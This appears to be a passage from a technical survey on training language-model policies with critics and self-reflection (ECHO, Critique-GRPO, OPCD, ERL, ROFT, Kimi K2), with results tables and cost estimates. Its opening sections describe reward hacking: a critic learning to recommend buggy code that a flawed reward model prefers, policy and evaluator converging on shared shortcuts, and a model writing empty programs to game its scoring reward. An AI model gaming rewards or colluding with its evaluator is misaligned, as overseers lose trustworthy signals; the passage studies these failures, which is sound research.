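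Suppose ECHO used a learned reward model that scored the short, buggy session code 0.9 and the longer, correct version 0.7. A critique that led the policy to replace the buggy code with the correct version would earn the critic $\ln(0.2/0.4)$, or -0.69, while a critique that led to the reverse change would earn +0.69. The critic would learn to recommend the bug, and the policy would learn to follow that advice. Training both models together could then find the reward model's errors faster than training the policy alone.

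Incomplete tests cause a different problem. If they never include two adjacent expired sessions, the buggy code gets full marks. ECHO instructs the critic to treat the official score as final and to return "none" for a perfect attempt. Even a critic that ignored this and described the bug could not earn a reward, because no revision can score higher than 1.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), updating the evaluator reduces its mismatch with the policy, but the two can settle on shared shortcuts if they adapt to each other without outside grounding. The training record may not reveal this, because the same record of a flawed verifier's verdicts can fit different histories of true correctness, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows.

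The damage can be large even when a checker measures something relevant. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training on an exact checker for 150 steps raised a policy's true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Training on a checker that measured only recall taught the policy to add more citations. The policy then scored 0.974 on that checker, but its true score fell to 0.692.

Outside verification, as in *RLAC*, addresses part of the objection. The critic can't earn a reward by inventing a fault, because a validator has to confirm it, and the policy can't pass a check just by sounding convincing. Training depends heavily on the validator. When its verdicts were random, accuracy fell below that of the untrained policy, even though the critic was still being updated.

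Even a good validator checks only what the critic proposes. In the biography task, it could tell whether a fact was right but not whether the biography left out something important, so the policy trained with the frozen critic could do well by writing less. The kind of error matters as well as the number. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer, two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a verifier led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

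Even correct outside labels don't prevent every form of collusion. *V1* (2026) trains one model both to write programs and to score them, with test cases determining both rewards. If training includes pairs of wrong programs, the model can earn the scoring reward by writing empty programs, because these are easy to mark as wrong. Using separate models removes the direct incentive, as long as the policy isn't rewarded for producing outputs that are easier for the critic to score.

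*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends detecting shared errors by scoring the policy's output twice, once with the verifier used in training and once with a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. If only the first score rises, the policy has probably learned to satisfy its own verifier. The panel has to be independent in practice, since several language models may share a preference for short code.

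In RLHF, people can provide the outside checks, but RLAC's smallest biography run needed 38,400 checks. Checking only a sample would take less work, and RFPO provides some evidence that partial checking helps. When Li and colleagues used the real answer checker on a random half of the answers and the frozen value function on the rest, the reward's excess of passes grew to only 1.3 points, compared with about five when the value function scored every answer. Part of that reduction was guaranteed because the checked half had correct rewards by construction, but the excess on the unchecked half was also lower, at 2.6 points.

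For mathematics, that outside check is an answer key. A person checking session code could run the case the critic describes. Matters of taste have no such test, so the best available check is to have people judge the current policy's answers afresh. Those judgements are still needed when the critic is updated, and none of these experiments used them as the reward during training.

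## Training a policy to improve without a separate critic

Updating a critic alongside the policy means training two models at once, and a policy that relies on critiques needs both to answer a user. Researchers have avoided this in two ways. Some use a separate critic during training but deploy the policy alone, so training has to move the critic's contribution into the policy's weights. Others have one model do both jobs, writing critiques or reflections on its own attempts. In both cases, the finished policy usually answers without a critique.

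### Asking for revisions only when every answer fails

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all fail, and such groups can remain common after training. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, a Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with GRPO still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training problems. The researchers gave the policy feedback on those problems and let it revise its answers. It solved 7% of the problems when told only that its answer was wrong, and no more when also given the correct final answer. It solved 55% when given a critique that worked through the solution step by step.

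They argue theoretically that a critique shrinks the search. Suppose a solution has $L$ steps and each step has $S$ options. A policy that learns only whether the whole solution is right may have to try $S^L$ sequences. If a critique identifies the first wrong step, the policy can fix one step at a time, in at most $S \times L$ tries. With five steps and ten options each, that is 50 tries instead of 100,000. Real critics mislocate errors and real policies don't guess at random, so the calculation shows why locating an error helps but not how much it helps in practice.

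Zhang and colleagues built this into a training method, Critique-GRPO:

1. The policy samples a group of answers, and an answer key or a critic marks each one right or wrong.
2. If any answer is right, training proceeds much as in GRPO. If all are wrong, the policy receives a critique of each answer and revises it.
3. The algorithm adds a few of the revisions to the group, choosing right ones first.
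4. The policy trains on both the original answers and the revisions. It treats each revision as an answer to the original problem, with the critique removed from the input.

Suppose all four answers to the request about expired sessions delete items inside the loop, and one revision builds a new list and passes the tests. The five rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.2. Critique-GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the failed answers get advantages of -0.2 and the revision gets +0.8. Without a successful revision, all the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from this prompt.

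The policy would rarely have written such a revision by itself, so some of its tokens have low probability without the critique. Critique-GRPO gives these tokens more influence by replacing the usual probability ratio with

$$\rho = \frac{p}{p+\gamma}$$

where $p$ is the token's current probability given only the problem and the earlier tokens, and $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a token with probability 0.1 pulls on the policy almost three times as hard as one with probability 0.9. The method also drops the KL penalty, which would resist large moves towards unfamiliar answers.

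Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over eight sets of mathematics, science and general questions:

| Training | Feedback on failed groups | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 32.0% |
| GRPO | None | 41.2% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty and normalising terms | None | 42.7% |
| Critique-GRPO | "Incorrect" | 44.6% |
| Critique-GRPO | "Incorrect", with the right answer | 45.3% |
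| Critique-GRPO | Critiques by Llama-3.1-405B | 46.8% |
| Critique-GRPO | Critiques by GPT-4o | 47.1% |
| Critique-GRPO | Critiques by DeepCritic-7B | 48.0% |

The third row is the fair baseline because it includes the same changes to GRPO that Critique-GRPO makes. Compared with that baseline, a bare verdict adds 2.0 points and written critiques add 4.1 to 5.3. The best critic, DeepCritic-7B, was also the smallest, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for critiquing. In the runs with written critiques, the critic's verdict also set the reward, so DeepCritic-7B may have given better advice, more accurate rewards or both.

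In an ablation with GPT-4o as critic, adding one randomly chosen revision per group raised the average from 42.7% to 43.3%, and choosing correct revisions first raised it to 44.0%. Giving extra weight to unlikely tokens added the remaining 3.1 points. About two of those points came from AMC23, where the policy solved seven more of the 40 problems. On the other seven tests, the extra weight added about one point on average. The overall gain from critiques is probably real, since it recurs with other policies, but its size depends heavily on small test sets.

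### Teaching the first answer with the revision

Critique-GRPO adds revisions to make failed groups useful for training, whereas Song and colleagues use revisions as the main training signal for the first answer. In self-distillation, one of their two methods, the policy revises its answers using a judge model's critiques and is then trained to produce the good revisions from the original prompt alone.

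The choice of baseline matters here. GRPO would compare the revisions with one another, but good critiques make nearly all the revisions right, and the comparison then gives no signal. Song and colleagues compare each revision $y_1^i$ with the average first answer instead:

$$A_i = R(x,y_1^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x,y_0^j)$$

If all four first answers to the session request fail and all four revisions pass, every revision gets an advantage of +1. If half of the first answers pass, a revision that passes gets +0.5 and one that fails gets -0.5. The advantage for passing revisions shrinks as the policy's first answers improve. Training the policy only to imitate passing revisions would ignore the failed ones, and it worked less well in the experiments.

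Training the policy on its revisions introduces statistical bias, because it wrote them after reading critiques and they aren't a fair sample of what it would write from the prompt alone. The standard correction multiplies each update by the revision's probability without the critique, divided by its probability with it. This ratio is a product over every token. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is about 0.00004, and if each is 5% more likely, it is about 17,000. A few revisions would then dominate training. Song and colleagues dropped the correction and accepted the bias, which gave more stable training and better results than the corrected versions, even those that limited the weights.

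In Song and colleagues' other method, feedback modelling, reinforcement learning also trains the policy to predict the judge's critique of its answer. The critique supplies a learning signal at every token, even if the policy never answers correctly. With reward alone, a policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs on the order of a thousand attempts to get a usable estimate of the direction of improvement. Their theory, which applies to a simplified model early in training, is that predicting critiques improves answers by developing internal representations that rare rewards barely affect.

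They trained Llama-3.1-8B with critiques from the much larger Qwen3-235B. Answer checkers supplied the reward for puzzles and mathematics, and a judge model supplied it for stories. The scores are for the policy's first answer, without a critic:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, answer and revision | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
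| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The new methods' gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics. Ordinary training over both turns generally does little to improve the first answer, but it did improve it on Binary Matrix, which left the new methods little to add there. Feedback modelling did better than self-distillation on puzzles and mathematics, but worse on writing.

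The content of the critiques mattered, since self-distillation did clearly worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating whether the answer was right. But the judge was almost 30 times the size of the policy, and a model that can solve a puzzle can put much of the solution into its critique. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one, a problem that also affects Reflect-RL's use of GPT-4. Repeating the experiment with a judge no better than the policy at the task would help to separate this effect from the benefit of critique itself.

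### A weak critic for a stronger policy

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, rule out that explanation by using a critic smaller than the policy. They chose this setup because people may be unable to fully check the work of future models. A weak supervisor may be unable to solve a problem or grade an answer, yet still notice that the answer ignores a condition or skips a boundary case. The stronger policy can then use its own knowledge to fix the answer.

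The first experiments gave a larger model critiques from a smaller one, without any training. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, Qwen3-1.7B alone solved 40% and Qwen3-8B alone solved 72%. With critiques from the smaller model, Qwen3-8B solved 75%, a gain of two problems. On IFEval, critiques from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini raised the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 from 61.6% to 72.1%.

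A further comparison suggests that much of the IFEval gain came from the chance to revise. Jin and colleagues gave the policy 16 attempts per problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. In one condition they reused a single critique for all the attempts at a problem, choosing, where they could, one that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one:

| Condition | IFEval | GPQA Diamond (science questions) |
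|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Revision after a harmful critique | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Revision after a critique of that answer | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Even with harmful critiques, the policy scored ten points higher on IFEval than independent attempts did. Harmful critiques removed the whole benefit on the science questions, so the content of the critiques mattered much more there.

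The training method, on-policy critique distillation (OPCD), filters critiques because bad ones can do damage. The policy answers a prompt, the weak critic critiques the answer, and the policy revises it. OPCD keeps the critique only if the revision is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance for a revision. The first condition rejects critiques that lead the policy to a wrong answer. The second rejects vague critiques when the policy corrected its answer unaided.

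The revision has then served its purpose, and OPCD doesn't train on it. Training goes back to the original answer $y$ and compares the policy's next-token probabilities with and without the critique $c$ in its input:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\Big)$$

The probabilities on the right stay fixed as the target. Suppose the policy gives deletion a probability of 0.8 at the point where the session code deletes an item. After reading "the loop skips items", the same policy gives it 0.3. Training lowers the first probability towards the second, so the policy learns to act at that point as if it had read the warning. The policy doesn't need a finished solution to copy, so the critic doesn't have to write one.

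Phi-4's IFEval score without a critic rose from 61.6% to a best of 68.7% as training continued with fresh answers and critiques. On GPQA science questions, Qwen3-4B rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The peak gain is about five questions out of 121, and the same questions were used to identify the best round. The IFEval gain is more convincing because it persisted to the end of training. The experiments don't include an ordinary GRPO run, so it's unclear how much the critiques contributed beyond what the model could have learned from the correctness checks alone.

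Those checks are also in tension with the motive. OPCD allows a weak critic, but something else has to recognise a correct revision. If people can't judge the revised answer, they can't apply the filter in its present form. The rubric check alone might still remove irrelevant comments, but the results with harmful critiques suggest that checking for relevance isn't enough.

### One model that attempts, reflects and retries

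In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (ERL; Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes its own feedback. It attempts a task, receives a result from the environment and, if the reward is low, writes a reflection. It then tries again with the reflection in its input. A memory stores reflections that led to good results, and the policy can read them when it reflects on later tasks.

ERL uses reinforcement learning to update the model on both attempts and on the reflection, which earns the second attempt's reward. Training therefore makes useful reflections more likely and those that mislead the model less likely. In Reflect-RL's shared-model experiment, by contrast, the reflection tokens received no reward of their own, and the text collapsed.

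The model also learns to do without reflections. ERL adds a supervised loss on second attempts $y^{(2)}$ that earned some reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(r^{(2)}>0\big)\,\log \pi\big(y^{(2)} \mid x\big)\Big]$$

The input contains only the task $x$, so if a reflection about skipped items led the model to build a new list, this loss would train it to build the list without the reflection. Where rewards can be partial, an answer can meet the condition without earning full reward. On HotpotQA, an answer whose words only partly match the reference can earn 0.3, and the model then learns to imitate it.

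The tests included two grid games: FrozenLake, where the agent crosses ice without falling into a hole, and Sokoban, where it pushes boxes onto targets. Shi and colleagues didn't tell the models the rules, and both games paid a reward only for complete success. They gave GRPO ten attempts per task and ERL five first attempts and five retries, to roughly equalise the compute. The table gives final average reward, with a maximum of 1:

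| Model and task | GRPO | ERL | ERL without memory | ERL without written reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

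ERL beat GRPO in all six comparisons, with the largest gains in Sokoban. The last column shows results for a version in which the model saw its failed attempt and a general instruction to do better, but wrote no reflection. Qwen still scored 0.59 in Sokoban, so about two-thirds of its gain there came from retrying and imitating successes, and the rest came from reflections. In FrozenLake, Qwen did worse without reflections than with GRPO, so replacing some first attempts with second attempts doesn't always help.

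Memory helped much less, and it may have made Olmo worse at Sokoban. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model that reflects poorly can store an early mistake and keep reading it. A human reviewer's notes could cause the same problem if the system reused them without checking whether they applied to the next task.

ERL's gains were largest in games with unknown rules, where one failure can reveal something useful for many later attempts. The gains were smaller for the HotpotQA agent, whose task was more uniform and gave partial credit. In chat, ERL would need a person, a reward model or a user's complaint to supply the result that the model reflects on.

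### Learning only from the explanation

ERL combines three updates, so its results can't show what training on the reflection contributes. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) isolate that contribution in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*. In their method, retrospection-only fine-tuning (ROFT), a model attempts a programming task and then writes four short accounts of what happened. The instructions ask for a consequential decision, the evidence for or against it, any correction, and when the lesson would apply again.

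ROFT then trains the model to reproduce those explanations, given the record of the attempt. The model never trains on the actions themselves, and it doesn't retry the task with the explanation in context. ROFT uses both successful and failed attempts, without weighting them by reward or checking that the explanations are correct. Unlike ERL, which trains the model on the improved action, ROFT relies on the model getting better at its next attempt by learning to explain the previous one.

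Light and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 software tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repairs to Python projects. Training raised the share it solved from 44.2% to 49.2% with 20 ROFT updates, or to 48.0% with 40 GRPO updates. The methods differ by only six tasks, too few to show that ROFT produces a better policy, though a 9-billion-parameter model also did better with ROFT (58.8% against 55.8%). On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GRPO scored 25.3%, while the paper gives ROFT's score as 26.8% in the abstract and 29.0% in the main text.

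The time saving is clearer. ROFT reached 49.0% after 1.3 hours, whereas GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. The researchers chose training tasks to suit GRPO, keeping only those on which the untrained model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. ROFT doesn't need both outcomes, because a failed attempt still yields an explanation.

In other runs, the model was trained on a single task that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, the success rate was 1.75% on one such task and 3.29% on another. The original model may already have been capable of these rare successes, since a model with a true success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 attempts in a row about a third of the time, and one with a rate of 3.29% would do so about 12% of the time. Another task, on which success rose from 2 out of 64 to 12%, is stronger evidence of learning.

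A separate experiment showed that the content of the explanations can influence behaviour. When the model was asked how it could have more directly solved a task it had completed successfully, its later attempts used 12% fewer tokens and 13% fewer turns, although neither the loss nor a reward penalised length. This suggests that a developer could use human feedback in words to change what the model looks for in its own work, without turning the request into a score.

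ROFT has no way to reject a convincing but false explanation. Removing the official test result from the retrospection prompt left the score at 49.2%, probably because the record still contained the agent's own tests and error messages. An essay comes with no such evidence, so a model that wrongly explained why a reader disliked one would train on that explanation, and no reward would correct it.

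### Self-critique at the scale of Kimi K2

Kimi K2, a Chinese model with over a trillion parameters, combines self-critique with human preferences. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), its developers used answer keys and automatic tests where they could. For tasks that are hard to verify automatically, such as writing a research report, the model judged its own outputs.

The model learns to judge responses during supervised fine-tuning, from public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it writes several responses to a prompt and then acts as the critic, ranking them by comparing them in pairs. Three sets of written criteria guide the comparisons: general values the developers want, rules meant to block known ways of exploiting the reward, and criteria that human annotators write for particular kinds of instruction. The critic can weigh most of these criteria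 against its own judgement, but developers can make some mandatory.

This process could drift if the model came to prefer whatever it already wrote, so the developers keep training the critic on fresh answers to problems with checkable results. Learning to recognise sound work in mathematics and programming is meant to improve its judgements elsewhere. For the session code, the critic would learn from tests that a short answer can be wrong, but it would learn much less about which of two sound explanations a beginner would find clearer.

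The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* shows that developers can run self-critique in a very large training system, but it doesn't compare this design with a frozen or separate critic. The model's general performance can't replace that comparison or show how much self-critique added, because the same training included tool use, software tasks and many other rewards.

### Separate or shared weights

One reason to keep the critic separate is that updates that improve the policy's answers may damage its critiques. Feng, Lan and colleagues (2025) test this most directly in *Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization*. Their system, RetroAct, has a planner that acts and a reflector that writes notes after failures. The task environments provide the rewards. They trained the two roles as separate Llama models, then trained one model to do both.

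Using the same model to act and reflect barely affected performance on HotpotQA. It lowered performance by about 10% on ALFWorld and on InterCode, where the agent writes database queries. Feng and colleagues attribute this to how much acting and reflecting differ in each task. A HotpotQA agent plans and reflects in similar language, but an InterCode agent has to switch between SQL and prose. If they are right, the drop should be smaller for a chat model, whose answers and critiques are both prose.

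Capacity is another possible cause, since using two models of the same size instead of one doubles the number of weights available for learning. A fairer test would compare two 7-billion-parameter models with one 14-billion-parameter model. RetroAct also kept training on examples from a stronger model throughout reinforcement learning, which probably helped the shared model keep its reflections readable. Sharing might do more harm without those examples.

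Another argument for separation is that a critic with different weights may make different mistakes. A model that wrongly believes a loop is safe may write the bug and then approve it. The evidence on this is indirect. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Critique-GRPO using either an outside critic or the policy's own critiques, and the averages were almost identical, at 68.3% and 68.1%. GRPO reached 63.8%. (The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points from self-critique on AIME 2024 disagrees with its own results table, which shows 60% against 50%, or three problems out of 30.)

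A policy can therefore benefit from its own critiques in mathematics. The experiment didn't measure whether the two critics missed the same mistakes, so it doesn't show that shared errors are harmless. The risk should be greater where the critic's opinion is the only reward, as in K2's subjective tasks. Separate weights may not remove this risk, since a critic that starts as a copy of the policy will initially miss the same errors. A useful experiment would compare critics of equal accuracy whose errors overlap with the policy's to different degrees.

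Sharing weights between the policy and the critic clearly saves memory, at least when a separate critic would be as large as the policy. K2's parameters and accumulated gradients alone took about 6 terabytes of GPU memory during its initial training, and training a second model of that size would need as much again. But a separate critic can be much smaller. DeepCritic-7B outperformed a 405-billion-parameter critic in Critique-GRPO, and Jin and colleagues' critics were smaller than their policies. Critiques also take time to generate whether or not the weights are shared.

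Supporters of sharing also argue that the critic keeps pace with the policy because every update changes both. Light and colleagues tested something close to this by freezing the model that wrote the retrospections while the policy kept learning. The score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 49.2% to 47.4%, or nine tasks out of 500. When they also froze the model that produced the attempts, the score was 48.0%. Fresh attempts should have helped if old retrospections were the only problem, so they suggest that attempts and retrospections need to come from the same version of the model. With differences this small, chance could also explain the order of the scores.

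A shared critic can keep pace with the policy and still become inaccurate, because it changes with every policy update, including updates that exploit a flaw in the reward. AudioRSI's periodic copies are a compromise between a frozen critic and a fully shared one.

The best experimental support for sharing weights between the policy and the critic is that learning to criticise can improve the model's answers. In Song and colleagues' experiments, adding critique prediction to reinforcement learning over both turns raised first-answer accuracy on Knights and Knaves from 35% to 88%. ROFT improved a programming agent by training it on explanations alone. Training a separate critic to predict those texts could not produce either gain, because it would leave the policy unchanged.

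## How two-model training compares with training one policy

Reflect-RL, ECHO, Critique-GRPO and Experiential Reinforcement Learning (ERL) all beat policies trained without critiques or reflections in most of their tests. These results are hard to interpret because adding a critic usually changes other things too. The policy may get more attempts at each problem, extra training on its successes, or facts it would not otherwise have. Any of these can raise scores even if the advice itself has no effect.

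### Four conditions for a fair comparison

To isolate the effect of advice, a comparison needs equal generation, equal updates, equal information and equal help at deployment.

Equal generation means that both methods produce the same amount of text. If the policy writes correct session code in one attempt out of ten, GRPO with eight attempts gets at least one correct answer 57% of the time. If a critic then writes notes that the policy ignores, and the policy makes eight more attempts, that chance rises to 81%. More prompts therefore give a training signal, even though the notes contributed nothing. Nie and colleagues' gain from doubling the group size shows that this effect can be large.

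Equal updates means that both policies get the same number and kind of training steps. ERL trains on a successful retry twice, once through reinforcement learning and once by imitation. A single policy could also imitate its own successes, so a baseline that doesn't may lose for reasons unrelated to reflection. Much of Critique-GRPO's gain came from extra weight on unlikely tokens, which it applied only to revisions. Rare correct answers that the policy finds by itself also contain unlikely tokens, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the same weighting on them.

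Giving both methods the same information is harder, because the critic often reads something the policy doesn't. ECHO's critic reads the attempt's official score and the environment's scoring criteria. In SciWorld, a critic could help just by repeating the rule that the main steps must be done in order. ECHO's largest lead over GRPO, 14 points, was on DeepSearch. *No More Stale Feedback* suggests that ECHO improved quickly there because the scorer is very sensitive to answer format, which the critic could soon correct. A developer could put the formatting instruction in the policy's prompt instead, but the paper describes no baseline that does so.

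A fair comparison of the two training methods tests both policies with the same help. Suppose two policies each write correct code 60% of the time on their own. If one is tested alone and the other with a critic whose advice fixes a quarter of its failures, the second scores 70%, even though its training taught it nothing extra. A developer who plans to run the critic for every user would still benefit from the higher score, but the fair comparison would then be with a single policy that spends the same extra time checking its own work.

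No single baseline can always meet all four conditions. For example, if GRPO samples 16 answers to generate as much text as a policy and critic combined, it trains on more answers than the policy paired with the critic. A careful study would therefore include one baseline matched on the amount of generated text and another matched on updates.

### What one ECHO step costs

One step of ECHO's training takes 17 generations (a first attempt, eight critiques and eight new attempts), compared with eight for a GRPO baseline that samples eight answers. Yet *No More Stale Feedback* reports only 11% to 25% more wall-clock time. These are its measurements for Qwen3-4B in seconds, presumably per training step:

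| | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 10 | 14 | 10 | 17 |
| Eight critiques | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Eight new attempts | 272 | 541 | 192 | 581 |
| Other work (by subtraction) | 35 | 29 | 20 | 41 |
| ECHO total | 327 | 592 | 231 | 649 |
| GRPO total | 273 | 519 | 184 | 581 |
| Extra time | 19% | 14% | 25% | 11% |

The count of 17 is misleading because a critique is a single short reply and takes much less time than an attempt, which can involve many turns with the environment. ECHO makes nine attempts, 12.5% more than GRPO if GRPO makes eight. GRPO probably does make eight, since its attempts on WebShop took 259 seconds, close to the 272 seconds for ECHO's eight new attempts.

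ECHO took 54 seconds longer than GRPO on WebShop. The first attempt and the critiques took 20 of those seconds. The new attempts took 13 seconds longer than GRPO's attempts, which the paper attributes to longer inputs. The other 21 seconds presumably included updating the critic.

In that time, GRPO could have made one or two more attempts per task. If a policy succeeds on 10% of attempts, going from eight attempts to ten raises its chance of at least one success from 57% to 65%, so extra generation probably explains little of ECHO's lead.

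The overhead would be higher in ordinary chat, where an answer is one reply and a critique can be almost as long. Suppose answers average 500 tokens and critiques 300. GRPO with eight answers generates 4,000 tokens per prompt. ECHO's procedure would generate 500 for the first answer, 2,400 for eight critiques and 4,000 for eight new answers, which is over 70% more.

Critique-GRPO reports an even smaller overhead than ECHO. Over 300 steps, training took 245 GPU-hours instead of 240 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 315 instead of 296 for Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues limited the overhead by requesting revisions only when every first answer failed, and by generating text asynchronously to waste less GPU time. But these hours can't include the work of GPT-4o, which wrote the critiques in their main experiments and runs on OpenAI's servers. GPT-4o had to assess every first answer because its verdicts also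 set the reward, and its critiques were about 683 tokens each.

Training a second model also takes more memory. *No More Stale Feedback* gives no memory figures, so the ones here are rough estimates. Mixed-precision training with the Adam optimiser, a common setup, takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser's own records. A 4-billion-parameter critic therefore adds about 64 gigabytes, not counting the memory needed to process text. This is 4% of the total memory on the sixteen GPUs in the ECHO experiments, but a 70-billion-parameter critic would add about 1,120 gigabytes.

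A frozen critic needs much less memory than one being trained, because it requires only its weights, about 8 gigabytes for 4 billion parameters. The alternating schedule that Kim and colleagues used also saves memory, since only one of the two models trains at a time.

A developer with enough memory to train two 4-billion-parameter models could instead train one policy of about twice the size. ECHO's results come close to testing this choice. The Qwen3-4B policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter critic averaged 77.85 over the four environments, while a single Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with GRPO averaged 74.14. The smaller policy scored higher in all four. Its starting model doesn't seem to explain the lead, since Qwen3-4B averaged only 70.57 with GRPO. Still, the models come from different generations, and the newer one may be better at using a critic's advice. The comparison also assumes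 that the smaller policy was tested without its critic, which the paper doesn't confirm.

### Whether a second try would have been enough

*No More Stale Feedback* controls for the benefit of trying again. At early, middle and late points in training, the researchers compared the score of a first attempt with the average score of eight new ones, which the policy made either with critiques or from scratch. Late in WebShop training, attempts from scratch gained 0.23 points and attempts with critiques gained 7.54. On SciWorld the gains were 0.34 and 3.78. Attempts with critiques also gained much more than attempts from scratch at the early and middle points.

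This control should show a gain close to zero, because eight fresh attempts by the same policy should score the same on average as its first attempt. It rules out luck, but it doesn't test whether the policy could improve if given its failed attempt, its score or the scoring criteria. The critic receives all three, so some of the 7.54 points may come from the scoring information it receives rather than from its diagnosis. Giving the policy the same information and asking it to try again would separate the two effects.

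It is unclear whether ECHO's final scores were measured with a critique. With Qwen3-4B, ECHO finished 7.66 points ahead of GRPO on WebShop and 3.74 ahead on SciWorld, almost exactly the late gains from reading a critique. If the final scores include a critique, ECHO's policy may be no better than GRPO's when it works alone. The paper states that it follows the official evaluation protocols, which suggests that the policy was tested without a critic, so the match could be a coincidence. Reporting each final score with and without a critique would answer the question.

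Kim and colleagues ran better controls on WritingBench. They kept the prompts, first answers and policy the same and changed only the feedback given before the revision. They also counted every revision, including those that made the answer worse. The first answers averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback before the revision | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | +0.97 |
| The same general critique for every answer | +1.01 |
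| A TAISCORE critique of an answer to another prompt | +0.55 |
| The TAISCORE critique of this answer | +2.78 |

A second try with general encouragement therefore provides over a third of the gain, and the other 1.77 points depend on advice that fits the answer. The mismatched critiques came from the same critic and had the same style and typical length, so merely adding expert-sounding text doesn't produce the gain. They did slightly worse than no critique, perhaps because the policy tried to follow some of the irrelevant advice.

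Critiques from the frozen 120-billion-parameter critic produced a gain of 1.49 points, only 0.48 more than the general critique used as a control. About two-thirds of the gain was therefore available without specific advice.

A critique from another prompt is a weak control, though, because the policy may ignore advice that is clearly irrelevant, such as advice about a headphone comparison when the task is to write a martial-arts story. A critique of a different answer to the same prompt would be a harder test. It would contain relevant knowledge about the task but no diagnosis of the answer in question, so it would show how much the critic gains from reading that answer.

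The controls apply only to immediate revisions. Kim and colleagues did not train a policy on revisions written without a critique, although their judge could have selected the good ones in the same way. It is therefore unknown how much such a policy would improve.

ERL has the strictest control for information. In the control, which has no written reflections, the model sees its whole first attempt and the environment's feedback before trying again, while in the full method it sees only the task and the reflection. Qwen3-4B still did much better on Sokoban with reflections, even though they added no new facts about the failure. Stored reflections from other tasks can't explain the difference, because removing the memory that holds them didn't change the score. However, the full method also trains the model to write reflections, which adds updates that the control lacks.

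GRPO is at a larger information disadvantage in these games. In FrozenLake, the letters on the map are unexplained, and the message "The agent fell into the hole" appears only as the attempt ends. ERL can use that message when it retries the same map. A GRPO policy has no second attempt in which to use it, so it has to learn what a hole looks like from rewards of 0 and 1.

ERL is allowed the same number of attempts per task as GRPO and generates reflections in addition, but it skips the reflection and retry when the first attempt earns full reward. Shi and colleagues had tried reflecting on successes as well, but the model sometimes wrote shortcuts that worked only for the current example, and training became unstable. ERL also earned more reward than GRPO for the same training time, so extra computation is unlikely to explain its advantage.

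In Critique-GRPO, the baseline that comes closest to controlling for the information in critiques is a policy that receives them only after GRPO training. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO until it stopped improving. They then obtained critiques and revisions for the problems it still failed, and fine-tuned it on the filtered revisions. Its average accuracy rose from 41.2% to 43.2%, while Critique-GRPO reached 47.1%. They conclude that using critiques during online training works better than adding them afterwards.

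But the late version used ordinary GRPO, with the KL penalty and without the extra weight for unlikely tokens. In the paper's ablation, the changes to GRPO's objective added 1.5 points and the token weighting added 3.1, which together exceed the 3.9-point difference between the two methods. The timing of the critiques may therefore matter less than the comparison suggests, although gains in an ablation aren't always additive.

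Longer critiques didn't help either. Raising their average length from 683 to 2,079 tokens lowered accuracy from 47.1% to 46.0%. When the researchers reversed the critiques' conclusions, so that "correct" became "incorrect", performance fell and the policy's outputs became much more random. This shows that the critiques affected training, but it doesn't separate the effect of their advice from the effect of their verdicts, which normally set the reward.

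### The comparisons side by side

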